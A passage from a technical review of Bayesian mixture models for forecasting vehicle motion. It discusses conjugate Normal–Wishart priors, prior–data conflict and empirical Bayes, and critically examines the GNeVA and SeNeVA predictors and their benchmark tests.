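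Variational inference may reduce the accuracy of forecasts less than that of parameter estimates, since the noise around each centre often makes up most of a forecast's total uncertainty. Blei and colleagues cite several studies in which variational inference lost little accuracy in its predictive densities. When they fitted thirty clusters to colour histograms from 10,000 photographs, the variational algorithm was orders of magnitude faster than a general-purpose sampler.

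Local optima are a separate problem. Blei and colleagues ran the same mixture algorithm on a set of images from ten random starting positions, and it reached a different ELBO each time. Engineers can run the algorithm several times and keep the result with the highest ELBO, but that result may still not be the best possible.

The numbering of components is arbitrary, which complicates the posterior as well as ensembles of mixtures. If all components have the same prior, the posterior has $K!$ equivalent versions of each solution, and averaging over them gives every component the same centre. A variational fit describes only one version, which is enough for forecasting because the forecast does not depend on the numbering. Gibbs samplers also tend to stay in one version, so Celeux and colleagues recommend shuffling the labels at random after every sweep when all versions are needed. Giving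 the components different prior centres, as in the fork example, largely removes the ambiguity.

### A drone that avoids moving obstacles

Variational mixtures can forecast motion without a neural network. In *Trajectory Generation by Chance Constrained Nonlinear MPC with Probabilistic Prediction*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) used one to forecast moving obstacles so that a simulated quadcopter could avoid them. They fitted polynomials to the earlier and later parts of each trajectory, then fitted a single mixture to both sets of coefficients together. To forecast a new obstacle's motion, they computed the distribution of the later coefficients given the observed earlier ones.

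This conditioning step has a property that fitted Gaussians lack. The conditional covariance of a single Gaussian is the same for every observed past. For a Student-t component with $f$ degrees of freedom and $p$ past coefficients, the squared scale also contains the factor

$$\frac{f+\delta}{f+p},$$

where $\delta$ is the squared distance of the observed past from the component's centre, in units of its scale. An unfamiliar past therefore widens that component's forecast by formula. With $p=15$ and $f=20$, a past at $\delta=120$ doubles the forecast's standard deviation compared with a typical one at $\delta=15$. With $f=200$ the increase is only about 22%, so a component fitted to many trajectories reacts much less.

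Zhang and colleagues trained the mixture on 875 planned trajectories and tested it on 125 more from the same set. The mixture began with 30 components, of which 7 remained important. The paper's forecast formula keeps the Dirichlet weights with $\alpha_0=1$. With this formula, 23 empty components would together hold 23/905, or about 2.5%, of the probability before any past is observed. These components make the prior's broad forecast and would receive most of the weight for a past that fits none of the other seven. But Zhang and colleagues say the number of components fell because they fitted the weights as single values, which would remove the empty components and their share of the probability.

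Two printed settings for the Wishart distribution are probably misprints. The distribution has 5 degrees of freedom in 15 dimensions but needs more than 14, and its scale matrix is a covariance matrix, although the formula requires a precision matrix.

A controller then plans the quadcopter's path, subject to a limit of 5% on the probability of collision. It first merges the mixture into a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, and draws an ellipsoid around the obstacle's likely positions. Let $c$ be the nearest point of the ellipsoid, $s$ the quadcopter's position and $\kappa$ the unit vector from $c$ to $s$. The constraint is

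$$\kappa^{\top}(s-c)\ \ge\ \sqrt{2\,\kappa^{\top}\Sigma\,\kappa}\;\operatorname{erf}^{-1}(1-2\varphi),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the merged covariance, $\varphi=0.05$ is the limit and $\operatorname{erf}^{-1}$ is the inverse error function. The right-hand side is 1.645 standard deviations in the direction of $\kappa$, so a wider forecast makes the quadcopter keep further away.

Merging brings back the problem of fitting one bell curve to two exits, because the ellipsoid may centre on a place the obstacle will never visit. It also removes the heavy tails. This hardly matters at a 5% limit, where a Student-t with 7 degrees of freedom would need a margin of 1.60 standard deviations instead of the Gaussian's 1.645, but at 0.1% it would need 4.04 instead of 3.09.

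In a simulation with ten fixed and three moving obstacles, the quadcopter started avoiding the moving ones earlier and followed its planned route more closely than one whose controller made no predictions. Almost any reasonable forecast might have achieved this, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare theirs with a mixture fitted by maximum likelihood. On their desktop computer, the planner took an average of 0.093 seconds for each 0.05-second step, which is too slow for real flight. They report no test on obstacles that moved differently from those in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the forecasts would have widened when the quadcopter needed them to.

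## What the conjugate form costs

The Normal–Wishart distribution has exact formulas for averages and forecasts, so a predictor that uses them needs no sampling while the car is moving. A two-dimensional component has seven parameters: two for $\eta$, three for $V$, and one each for $\beta$ and $\nu$. A sampler that kept 1,000 draws of the mean and precision would store 5,000 numbers per component and average 1,000 Gaussian densities for every forecast.

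A conjugate prior saves more computation as the dimension grows. *A Bayesian method for combining theoretical and simulated covariance matrices* (2018), a paper on surveys of the large-scale structure of the universe, gives this as a reason to use one. Without a conjugate prior, a sampler has to explore roughly $p^2$ extra parameters for $p$ measurements.

The parameters can also be read as pseudo-counts, which makes them easy to interpret. The same paper turns the prior's degrees of freedom into an "effective number of simulations". More generally, *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior impact and prior--likelihood discordance* (2014) shows that many common conjugate priors act like a nominal sample of fixed size. But a few pseudo-counts can't represent every kind of ignorance.

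### Ignorance in the shape of noise

In the Normal–Wishart forecast, the uncertainty about the mean always equals the expected noise divided by $\beta$, so the epistemic share of the total variance is $1/(\beta+1)$ in every direction. In the roundabout example, observing four cars raised $\beta$ from 1 to 5, which reduced the share from a half to a sixth both along and across the road. The reduction would have been the same wherever the cars had ended up.

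This is correct when everything known about the mean comes from observed end points, because the average of $N$ positions has covariance $\Sigma/N$. It can fail badly when the predictor extrapolates. Suppose drivers at a miniature roundabout follow nearly the same line, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres across the road and 2 metres along it. The predictor was not trained on any such layout and may misplace the centre of the traffic by about 3 metres in either direction. Across the road, this possible error is much larger than the noise.

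No value of $\beta$ gives 3 metres of uncertainty both across and along the road. Getting 3 metres across the road requires $\beta=0.04/9\approx0.0044$, which makes the uncertainty along it 30 metres. Setting $\beta=4/9$ gives 3 metres along the road but only 0.3 metres across it. *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Generalized Linear Models* (2009) warns that conjugate priors that tie the mean to the variance can fit poorly when the dataset is small and its noise level varies.

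### One number for every variance

The variances are similarly restricted, because the single number $\nu$ sets the prior uncertainty for all of them. An engineer may know the scatter across a lane quite precisely from the lane's width but have little idea of the scatter along it. In two dimensions, giving a variance a relative uncertainty of 10% requires $\nu=205$. The variance along the lane then also has a prior uncertainty of 10%, and it takes about 200 cars to outweigh that prior.

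Alvarez, Niemi and Simpson (2014), in *Bayesian Inference for a Covariance Matrix*, describe two further defects of the inverse-Wishart, which is the same prior stated on the covariance instead of the precision. It gives almost no probability to variances near zero, and it links large variances to strong correlations. They drew 10,000 covariance matrices from it and found strong correlations mainly where both variances were large. This happens because a nearly singular precision matrix stretches a component far in one direction. Unless that direction lies along an axis, both variances are large and the correlation is strong.

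Alvarez and colleagues tested whether these defects affect estimates by simulating two-dimensional Gaussian data with standard deviations from 0.01 to 100, correlations from 0 to 0.99, and 10, 50 or 250 observations. They used a common default prior, with $\nu=D+1$ and $V^{-1}=I$. When the true standard deviation was small, this prior inflated the estimated standard deviation and pulled the estimated correlation towards zero. At a standard deviation of 0.01, both errors were still large with 250 observations. Three alternative priors did not have this problem.

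With the mean known to be zero, the update formula gives an expected covariance of $(I+S)/n$ after $n$ observations. For $n=250$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, the diagonal entries of $S$ are about 0.025, and the prior adds 1 to each, which is forty times as much. The estimated standard deviation is therefore about 0.064, more than six times the true value, and a true correlation of 0.99 is estimated as about 0.02.

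The size of the error depends on the units. Alvarez and colleagues also analysed yearly counts of ten bird species in a forest. The inverse-Wishart prior recovered the correlations between species well from total counts, but shrank them severely when the researchers divided the same counts by the number of surveys, about 500 a year. Rescaling each variable to unit variance first avoids the problem. Rescaling is harder in a mixture where all components share one prior, because a car in a queue may vary by centimetres and a car on a motorway by tens of metres.

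Alternatives to the conjugate prior are not always better. *Separable Geodesic Lagrangian Monte Carlo for Inference in 2-Way Covariance Models* (2025) notes that the inverse-Wishart prior tends to overestimate large eigenvalues when many others are near zero, yet two alternatives performed similarly to it in the paper's simulation. The simulation favoured the conjugate prior, though, because the true covariances were drawn from an inverse-Wishart distribution.

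### When the data contradict the prior

Statisticians use the term prior–data conflict for observations that would be very surprising if the prior were right. There would be such a conflict if the four cars were 8 metres further along the road with the same scatter, so that their mean was (10, 0) instead of (2, 0), because the prior still puts the mean near (0, 0). The table gives values along the road for the original model and for a second model in which the engineer fixes the noise variance at 1 in advance.

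| | Cars centred at 2 m | Cars centred at 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the forecast, both models | 1.6 m | 8.0 m |
| Expected noise, unknown precision | 2.24 | 17.6 |
| Uncertainty about the mean, unknown precision | 0.448 | 3.52 |
| Noise, known precision | 1 | 1 |
| Uncertainty about the mean, known precision | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With unknown precision, the expected noise rises to 17.6, although the observed variance is still 1. The cars agree closely, so the natural explanation is that the prior had the wrong centre. But $\beta=1$ means that the true mean should be within about one noise standard deviation of $\eta$, so a mean 10 metres away is evidence of very large noise. The posterior's $\beta$ is 5 in both columns, so five sixths of the forecast variance is aleatoric in each. A warning system that monitors the epistemic share would therefore detect no change. It would have to monitor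 the uncertainty about the mean itself, which rises almost eightfold.

Walter and Augustin (2009), in *Bayesian Linear Regression*, show that the expected noise is a weighted average of three estimates: the prior's expectation, the observed scatter, and the squared gap between prior and data. In the example, this is

$$\frac{1\times4+3\times\tfrac43+1\times80}{5}=17.6 .$$

The 80 comes from the gap. Its weight in the numerator stays at 1, so its effect on the expected noise shrinks only as the number of cars grows. With 40 cars centred at 10 metres, the expected noise is still about 3.5, and with 400 it is about 1.3.

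With known precision, the uncertainty about the mean does not respond to conflict between the prior and the data. Its variance is $1/(\beta+N)$, which does not depend on the observed positions. The posterior is centred at 8 metres with a standard deviation of 0.45 metres. The cars' average is 4.5 standard deviations from that centre, and the prior mean is 18 standard deviations from it. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) describes the result as an undesirable compromise that is consistent with neither source.

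The Dirichlet prior on the mixture weights has the same weakness. In an example from Walter and Augustin, the prior gives a category a probability of 0.25, with the strength of five observations, and all ten new observations fall into that category. The estimate rises to 0.75, but its variance falls from 1/32 to 3/256. If the category were an exit, the predictor would become more certain of that exit's share of the traffic just after the data had contradicted the prior.

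The Normal–Wishart adds noise only in the direction of the gap, so the variance across the road stays at 1.0 in the example. But a diagonal gap creates a correlation that wasn't in the cars' data. If their mean were (10, 3), the expected noise along and across the road would have a correlation of 0.73. Walter and Augustin found a broader problem in linear regression, because a wrong prior for one coefficient increases the variance of all the coefficients by the same factor. If a forecast depended on speed and road curvature, a bad guess about curvature would make the effect of speed look uncertain too.

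Conjugacy does make conflicts between the prior and the data easy to detect. Before any cars are observed, the prior's forecast for the average position of four of them is a Student-t with three degrees of freedom. This gives a 22% probability that the average is at least 2 metres from the guess, but only a 0.45% probability that it is at least 10 metres away. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) recommends separate checks on the priors for the mean and the variance. The check on the mean gave a tail probability of about $1.7\times10^{-10}$ for a simulated sample that conflicted only with the prior on the mean, and 0.915 for one that conflicted only with the prior on the variance. These checks need observed outcomes, so they can't help with the first car at an unfamiliar roundabout.

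### Fitting the prior to the data

How much harm a conflict does depends on the values the engineer chose for the prior's parameters. *Prior elicitation for Bayesian estimation of single-subject connectivity networks* (2026) gives a rule for setting the scale matrix and $\nu$ from the expected size and variability of correlations, which might come from a reference group of brain scans. Where no such group exists, many researchers use empirical Bayes, which chooses the parameters from the data being analyzed.

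The usual version maximises the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the component's mean and precision. Rizzelli, Rousseau and Petrone (2024), in *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning*, point out that the log marginal likelihood is a sum of scores, one for each observation as forecast from those before it. The method therefore selects the prior that would have forecast the data best.

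This works well when the data contains many similar groups. Suppose an engineer has recordings from hundreds of exits, the noise variance at each is 1, and the true means differ from the prior's centre by about 3 metres. The fit would then set $\beta$ near 1/9, which is far better than an arbitrary 1. *A proof of consistency and model-selection optimality on the empirical Bayes method* (2022) proves that such estimates approach the right values in linear models as the number of parameters grows. *Asymptotic behaviour of the empirical Bayes posteriors* (2015) shows that empirical Bayes and a hierarchical prior, which puts a further prior on $\beta$ and the other parameters, converge on the truth at the same rate. These results concern large samples, so they give little reason to trust an estimate based on four cars.

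With a single group, the method can remove exactly the uncertainty that the prior was meant to represent. The marginal likelihood is an average of the likelihood, so it can't exceed the likelihood's maximum, and a prior concentrated on the maximum-likelihood values reaches that maximum. Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo (2012), in *Bayes and empirical Bayes*, work through the case of a Gaussian with known noise. Applied to the four cars centred at 10 metres, with a noise variance of 1, their formulas give:

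| Fitted from the data | Prior centre | Prior variance of the mean | Posterior variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre only | 10 m | 1 (fixed) | 0.20 |
| Variance only | 0 m (fixed) | 99.75 | 0.25 |
| Both | 10 m | 0 | 0 |

Fitting only the variance handles this conflict well, because the prior widens until it allows a mean of 10 metres. But if the cars' average had been within half a metre of the prior centre, the fitted variance would have been zero. When the prior centre is exactly right, this happens 68% of the time. Fitting both the centre and the variance always gives a variance of zero, which brings back the point estimate. Petrone and colleagues conclude that users should not combine such families of priors with this kind of fitting.

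The same collapse can occur with other parameters. *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem* (2010) proves that the fitted probability of including a variable is exactly 0 if the model with no variables explains the data best, and exactly 1 if the model with all of them does. *Empirical Bayes for Data Integration* (2025) suggests excluding extreme values or adding a weak prior against them. Its default prior gives each inclusion probability at least a 95% chance of being between 0.001 and 0.999. A motion predictor could similarly cap $\beta$ and $\nu$.

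For mixtures, Rizzelli and colleagues study the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha_0$, which controls whether surplus components empty out. Rousseau and Mengersen had shown that they do in large samples if $\alpha_0$ is below half the number of free parameters per component. This allows a wide range of values, such as anything below 2.5 for a two-dimensional Gaussian with unknown mean and precision. Rizzelli and colleagues prove that the fitted $\alpha_0$ falls towards zero as data accumulates, but only very slowly. In a simulation with ten components and 400 points from two well-separated Gaussians, the fitted value was 0.63, which improved on the common default of 1 but still favoured too many components. A formula based on an estimate of the true number of components gave 0.02, and the prior then favoured the correct number, two.

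Engineers can also fit the prior within a larger model, as Lu and colleagues do in their motion predictor and Linderman and colleagues do for the strength of a prior on image features. Many groups then share one prior, so the collapse is less likely. The fitted prior still describes variation among the *training* groups, which is a more serious concern for unfamiliar inputs. If all the training roundabouts are large and similar, the best-scoring prior is narrow, and the forecast for a miniature one will return to that prior.

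### Other priors and their computing costs

The most flexible alternative separates the scales from the correlations. It writes the covariance as

$$\Sigma=\operatorname{diag}(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_D)\;R\;\operatorname{diag}(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_D),$$

and gives each standard deviation $\sigma_i$ its own prior and the correlation matrix $R$ another. A common choice for $R$ is the LKJ prior, named after Lewandowski, Kurowicka and Joe, whose density is proportional to a power of the determinant $|R|$. The engineer can then be confident about the scatter across the lane and vague about the scatter along it. Alvarez and colleagues point out that above about ten dimensions the LKJ prior concentrates on weak correlations, which would be a poor assumption for successive positions on a path.

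The posterior then has no closed form. Alvarez and colleagues used Stan, a general-purpose sampling program, and found that separate priors needed little more computation than the conjugate one, since Stan samples in either case. They ran at least three chains of 1,000 draws for each dataset. That is acceptable for one analysis on a desktop computer, but a motion predictor has to handle several components in every new scene. A compromise keeps the inverse-Wishart and makes its scale matrix random, which gives each standard deviation a heavy-tailed prior that allows values near zero. Each step of a Gibbs sampler still has a closed form, but the full posterior does not.

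A prior with heavier tails for the mean can handle conflict between the prior and the data. In the known-precision example, replacing the Gaussian prior with a Student-t with three degrees of freedom and the same scale moves the posterior centre from 8 metres to about 9.9, so the data almost completely overrides the prior. The computation then requires numerical integration, or an extra random scale that the algorithm updates in each round. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* recommends discarding a conflicting prior in this way but assumes that the data is reliable. If a failing sensor had produced the four positions, the prior would have been more reliable than the data.

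*Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* (Walter and Coolen, 2016) updates a set of conjugate priors instead of committing to one. If $\beta$ may be anything from 1 to 4, four cars centred at 2 metres give forecast centres from 1.0 to 1.6 metres, while four centred at 10 metres give centres from 5 to 8. The interval grows from 0.6 to 3 metres, a warning that a single prior does not provide. If only $\eta$ varies across the set, the interval has the same width whatever the data, so it gives no such warning. Each update is still a formula, but the planner receives a range of forecasts and needs a rule for acting on it.

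The simplest way to remove the link between mean and noise is to give the mean its own Gaussian prior, independent of the precision. The software package *dirichletprocess* (2026) offers both versions for mixtures and has to sample from the posterior when the priors are separate. Görür and Rasmussen (2010), in *Dirichlet Process Gaussian Mixture Models*, compared the two and obtained better density models from the separate priors, with little or no extra computation. Any method for mixtures already has to iterate because the labels are unknown, so an extra step adds little computation.

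Separate priors reduce the problem but do not remove it. Along the road, we can give the mean its own Gaussian prior with variance 4, the same variance as in the conjugate prior, and leave the prior on the noise unchanged. For the cars centred at 10 metres, numerical integration then gives an expected noise of about 20 and an uncertainty of about 8 in the mean. The epistemic share rises from 17% under the conjugate prior to 29%, but most of the surprise still counts as noise.

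Most of the convenient formulas survive this change. If the approximate posterior treats the mean as Gaussian with centre $m$ and covariance $C$, independent of a Wishart precision, the average squared distance is

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-\mu)^{\top}\Lambda(y-\mu)\big]=\nu\,(y-m)^{\top}V(y-m)+\nu\operatorname{tr}(VC).$$

The penalty in the ELBO also keeps its formula, and $C$ can take any shape. In two dimensions, this adds two numbers per component. The forecast's density is no longer a Student-t and has no closed form, but its covariance is still a sum, $V^{-1}/(\nu-D-1)+C$. A motion predictor could therefore represent large ignorance but little noise across a lane, and still need no sampling to fit its parameters or report the two kinds of uncertainty.

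## A motion predictor built on the conjugate mixture, and its tests

GNeVA, a motion predictor by Lu and colleagues, uses the standard Normal–Wishart prior, which ties uncertainty about the mean to the noise. A neural network outputs $\eta$, $\beta$, $V$ and $\nu$ for each component, and the Student-t formula turns them into a forecast without sampling. The published tests measure how accurately GNeVA predicts positions on unfamiliar roads, but not whether its forecasts widen there.

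### The argument for a prior

Lu and colleagues object to networks that output fitted means and covariances because training optimises those outputs for the training data, which may leave them unsuited to an unseen road. They accept that a larger network or more varied training data can reduce the problem, but they consider data collection and tuning too expensive. They instead treat the means and precisions as uncertain and give them a conjugate prior.

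The exact updates would then produce a posterior from the recorded end points. Lu and colleagues reject this step too, because such a posterior would describe only the training set. Instead, they train a network to output the posterior's parameters from the scene ahead, which is called amortised inference. This lets the predictor handle a continuous range of scenes, which the plain updates cannot do. However, a network that extrapolates a covariance badly may extrapolate $\eta$, $\beta$, $V$ and $\nu$ just as badly, so the prior alone does not resolve the original objection.

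### From a scene to a forecast

GNeVA first forecasts where the car will be at the end of the prediction period and then fills in the path. Lu and colleagues assume that the end point accounts for most of the uncertainty in a long path. Forecasting the end point first also keeps $D$ at 2, so the expected covariance is finite if $\nu$ is above 3.

The system represents lanes and past tracks as chains of short line segments. One encoder turns the lanes into lists of numbers, called features, and another does the same for the tracks. Two attention modules, which learn how much weight to give each feature, then combine them. The context module receives the map, the target car's track and the tracks of other vehicles, and its output determines $\eta_k$ and $\beta_k$. The interaction module receives only the tracks and determines $V_k$ and $\nu_k$. With $m$ for the map and $h$ for the tracks, the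 posterior for component $k$ is

$$q(\mu_k,\Lambda_k\mid m,h)=\mathcal N\big(\mu_k\mid\eta_k(m,h),\,(\beta_k(m,h)\Lambda_k)^{-1}\big)\;\mathcal W\big(\Lambda_k\mid V_k(h),\,\nu_k(h)\big).$$

Lu and colleagues do not condition the precision on the map because they think uncertainty comes from changing traffic and that a static map would introduce spurious correlations. However, their equation for the posterior (equation 6) does condition the precision on the map, and it omits the tracks. This is almost certainly a misprint, since both the main text and the supplement's account of the interaction module leave the map out.

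This design limits how a component can react to an unfamiliar road. Suppose that for one exit of a large roundabout the network outputs $\beta=4$, $\nu=8$ and $V^{-1}=\operatorname{diag}(10,\,2.5)$. The expected noise is $\operatorname{diag}(2,\,0.5)$ and the total variance is $\operatorname{diag}(2.5,\,0.625)$, which gives standard deviations of 1.6 metres along the exit and 0.8 metres across it. If we swap in the map of a miniature roundabout but keep the same tracks, $V$ and $\nu$ cannot change, so the component can widen only through a lower $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 would double both standard deviations, but the component would keep its shape and direction even if the new exit pointed another way.

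The assumption is also doubtful for ordinary noise. Drivers' positions usually vary more along a lane than across it, and the map shows the lane's direction. Without the map, the interaction module can infer that direction only from the tracks, and on an otherwise empty road the only track is the target car's.

The component weights come from a separate network, the proxy, which receives the context features. Its outputs $\tilde\pi_k$ are single values with no Dirichlet prior, so GNeVA cannot represent ignorance about how many drivers take each exit. The complete forecast for the end point $y$ is

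$$p(y\mid m,h)\approx\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tilde\pi_k(m,h)\;\mathrm{St}_{\nu_k-1}\!\left(y\;\Big|\;\eta_k,\ \frac{\beta_k+1}{\beta_k(\nu_k-1)}V_k^{-1}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{St}_f$ is a Student-t density with $f$ degrees of freedom.

### Training with a closed-form bound

Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO) over the recorded scenes. For one scene with true end point $y$ and responsibilities $r_k$, it is

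$$\sum_{k}r_k\,\mathbb E\big[\log\mathcal N(y\mid\mu_k,\Lambda_k^{-1})\big]-\sum_k\big(A_k+B_k\big)-\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,\pi),$$

where $A_k$ is the penalty for moving a component's mean away from the prior and $B_k$ is the penalty for moving its precision. With a subscript 0 for the prior's parameters, the penalties are

$$\begin{aligned}
A_k&=\tfrac12\beta_0\nu_k(\eta_k-\eta_0)^{\top}V_k(\eta_k-\eta_0)+\tfrac D2\Big(\frac{\beta_0}{\beta_k}-\log\frac{\beta_0}{\beta_k}-1\Big),\\
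B_k&=\tfrac12\Big[\nu_k\big(\operatorname{tr}(V_0^{-1}V_k)-D\big)-\nu_0\log|V_0^{-1}V_k|+2\log\frac{\Gamma_D(\nu_0/2)}{\Gamma_D(\nu_k/2)}+(\nu_k-\nu_0)\,\psi_D\big(\tfrac{\nu_k}2\big)\Big].
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\psi_D(\nu/2)$ is the sum of digamma terms that appears in $\mathbb E[\log|\Lambda|]$. Every term in the loss has a closed form, so training doesn't require sampling the mean or precision.

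The training process also fits the prior's parameters, and the paper's formulas give all components the same prior, which can make that prior broad. Suppose the exits are 10 metres from the common centre $\eta_0$ and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre. The first term of $A_k$ is then $50\beta_0$ for each exit, so training favours a small $\beta_0$. With $\beta_0=0.02$, the prior's standard deviation for a component's mean is about 7 metres. This could help on an unfamiliar road, where a component that returned to the prior would give a very broad forecast. But the ELBO penalises departures from the prior only in the training scenes, and nothing makes the network return to it elsewhere.

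As in the earlier variational updates, each responsibility should be proportional to the component's weight times the exponential of its expected log-density, but the paper's equation 7 omits the exponential. For two equally weighted components with expected log-densities of −2 and −10, the printed equation would give the better-fitting component a responsibility of 17% instead of 99.97%. The supplement starts from the correct logarithmic form, so this too looks like a misprint rather than a fault in the method.

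Computing the responsibilities requires the true end point, which is unknown while the car is driving. The proxy network therefore predicts them from the scene alone, and is trained by minimising $-\sum_k r_k\log\tilde\pi_k$. Lu and colleagues separately train the network that completes the path, giving it the true end points.

### How the choice of six end points affects the score

Like MultiPath++, GNeVA has to reduce its forecast to six paths for the benchmarks. It chooses six end points using non-maximum suppression, which picks the most probable candidate, removes others too close to it, and repeats. Two candidates are too close if circles drawn around them overlap by more than a set fraction. With a radius of 2 metres and no overlap allowed, the selected points are at least 4 metres apart.

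This spacing suits the scores well. Six separate circles with a radius of 2 metres cover about 75 square metres, and the Argoverse miss rate treats a scene as a success if the car ends in any of them. Lu and colleagues tested several radii with no allowed overlap:

| Circle radius | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.324 m | 0.770 m | 10.6% |
| 1.0 m | 0.311 m | 0.732 m | 9.5% |
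| 1.5 m | 0.299 m | 0.693 m | 8.5% |
| 2.0 m | 0.295 m | 0.639 m | 7.8% |
| 2.5 m | 0.295 m | 0.673 m | 7.2% |
| 3.0 m | 0.297 m | 0.676 m | 6.6% |

Increasing the radius from 0.5 to 2 metres cut the final error by 17%, to 0.639 metres, although only the selection of points had changed. This matches GNeVA's main result on INTERACTION, a public collection of driving recordings from several countries. GNeVA's error there was 0.64 metres, compared with 0.67 for TNT, an earlier predictor that also starts from end points. Every other setting in the test, including two that allowed some overlap at a radius of 2 metres, gave an error of at least 0.67 metres. The lead over TNT may therefore be due more to one favourable setting than to the Bayesian mixture.

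The other benchmark results were also close. On the Argoverse validation set, GNeVA had a minFDE of 1.06 metres, compared with 1.08 for the best of three other models, but its minADE of 0.78 metres was the worst of the four. On INTERACTION, its minADE was 0.25 metres, compared with 0.21 for TNT.

### Accuracy on other kinds of road

INTERACTION labels each recording as highway merging, an intersection or a roundabout. Lu and colleagues trained GNeVA on one kind of road and tested it on another. Each cell gives minADE and minFDE in metres, for forecasts three seconds ahead:

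| Tested on | Trained on intersections | Trained on roundabouts | Trained on full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections | 0.56 / 1.41 | 0.56 / 1.39 | 0.31 / 0.73 |
| Roundabouts | 0.61 / 1.56 | 0.44 / 1.08 | 0.32 / 0.76 |

The intersection-trained model had higher errors on roundabouts than on intersections, by about 8% in minADE and 10% in minFDE according to Lu and colleagues. This compares one model on two kinds of road, which may not be equally difficult. The gap is much larger when two models are compared on the same roundabouts. The roundabout-trained model had a minADE of 0.44 and a minFDE of 1.08, and training on intersections instead raised these errors by 39% and 44%.

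The opposite test gave a better result. On intersections, the roundabout-trained model did as well as the intersection-trained model, with a slightly lower minFDE. Its errors were still 27% and 29% higher than on roundabouts, so intersections may simply be harder to predict.

The final column shows that training on the full dataset almost halved the errors on intersections, even compared with the model trained only on intersections. This complicates both comparisons, because the models trained on one kind of road may have had too little data to do well anywhere. The results again support training on a wide range of roads, but they don't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

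Lu and colleagues also tested GNeVA across datasets, where the cities and sensors differ as well as the roads:

| Trained on | Argoverse: minADE / minFDE | Argoverse: miss rate | INTERACTION: minADE / minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 0.78 / 1.06 m | 10% | 0.37 / 0.91 m |
| INTERACTION | 0.92 / 1.34 m | 15% | 0.25 / 0.64 m |

They conclude that performance fell more when they trained on INTERACTION and tested on Argoverse than the other way round, and attribute this to Argoverse's greater diversity. The minFDE results only weakly support this conclusion. Compared with training and testing on the same dataset, training on the other dataset raised minFDE by 0.28 metres (26%) on Argoverse and 0.27 metres (42%) on INTERACTION. The increase on Argoverse was therefore only 0.01 metres larger, and it was smaller as a percentage.

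Lu and colleagues suggest that this may have happened because the network had not learned a general enough mapping from scenes to posterior parameters. The same kind of failure led them to reject fitted means and covariances.

### What the experiments do not test

None of the experiments removes the prior, and Lu and colleagues did not run any rival predictor in the tests on unfamiliar roads. GNeVA's performance in those tests could therefore come from its two-stage design, its attention modules or its selection of end points rather than from the prior. A direct comparison would keep the encoders, proxy and selection method, replace the Normal–Wishart outputs with fitted means and covariances, and repeat the same tests.

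None of the experiments scores the uncertainty either. The predicted widths affect the accuracy scores only by changing which end points GNeVA selects. A simple check would count how often the true end point falls inside a region that should contain it 90% of the time, separately for familiar and unfamiliar places. Another would test whether low values of $\beta$ coincide with large errors. A further question is whether the predicted $\beta$ reflects the amount of relevant data.

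Lu and colleagues show heat maps of the forecast for six scenes, three of them from places absent from the training data. In an unseen merging scene, the forecast has separate clusters in two adjacent lanes, which fits the two manoeuvres the driver might make. But in a scene with a small roundabout, unlike the large ones common in the training data, GNeVA followed the shape of the road but predicted only the path to the nearest exit. Widening the component on that path would cover the other exits poorly, since much of the added probability would fall between them. A prior on the mixture weights would address this more directly, provided the mixture had components at the other exits.

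Another set of heat maps shows one roundabout scene with different amounts of the map removed. With no lanes, the forecast concentrated around the past track of a vehicle that the target might be following. When the map included lanes within 5 metres, the forecast spread out, and at 10 metres it narrowed again. Lu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that GNeVA uses the road layout sensibly. The result is less reassuring about GNeVA's uncertainty estimates, because the forecast was narrow when the model had the least information. Following the vehicle in front is a reasonable guess, but a forecast that reflected the missing map should also have allowed for other routes.

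The tracks were the same in every version of the scene, so $V$ and $\nu$ should not have changed. The spreading and narrowing must have come from the centres, the weights and $\beta$. The heat maps don't show which of these caused it, and only a change in $\beta$ would reflect a change in the model's epistemic uncertainty about a component.

### SeNeVA and the entropy of unseen places

Lu, Cui and colleagues did measure uncertainty in their Sequential Neural Variational Agent (SeNeVA), a predictor from the same year with the same lead author. It forecasts the displacement at every time step instead of starting from the end point. The paper's title calls the method a "variational Bayesian mixture", but SeNeVA has no prior on the components' means or precisions.

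SeNeVA's priors apply to two other quantities. One is a latent variable at each step, which is unobserved and links successive displacements. The other is the component label, whose values each have prior probability $1/K$. Lu, Cui and colleagues justify this uniform prior by assuming that the dataset covers all driver intentions equally. Given a value of the latent variable, the network outputs a single mean and covariance for each displacement. Averaging over the latent variable therefore captures the different futures possible under the fitted network, but not uncertainty about the network's parameters.

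The test used 22,498 scenes from INTERACTION, of which 7,898 came from places absent from the training data. Lu, Cui and colleagues compared the entropy of SeNeVA's forecasts with that of an ensemble built from VectorNet, an earlier motion predictor:

| Road type | SeNeVA, seen | SeNeVA, unseen | Ensemble, seen | Ensemble, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 422.64 | 429.28 | 90.98 | 87.69 |
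| Roundabout | 428.12 | 431.17 | 95.59 | 104.62 |
| Intersection | 429.60 | 427.13 | 92.73 | 76.37 |

On unseen places, SeNeVA's entropy rose by 1.5% for merging and 0.6% for roundabouts, and fell by 0.5% for intersections, according to the paper's text. (The values in the table give changes of 1.6%, 0.7% and 0.6%.) The ensemble's entropy rose by 9.4% for roundabouts, and fell by 3.6% for merging and 17.6% for intersections.

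These percentages are hard to interpret because the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on its units. The forecast has thirty steps with two coordinates each, so measuring in centimetres instead of metres would add $60\ln100\approx276$ to SeNeVA's entropy. The differences would stay the same, but every percentage would shrink.

A better comparison takes the variation between scenes into account. The paper gives a figure in brackets after each entropy, apparently a standard deviation across scenes. If so, and if the entropies are roughly normally distributed, we can estimate the probability that a random unseen scene has a higher entropy than a random seen one:

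| Road type | SeNeVA | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 91% | 38% |
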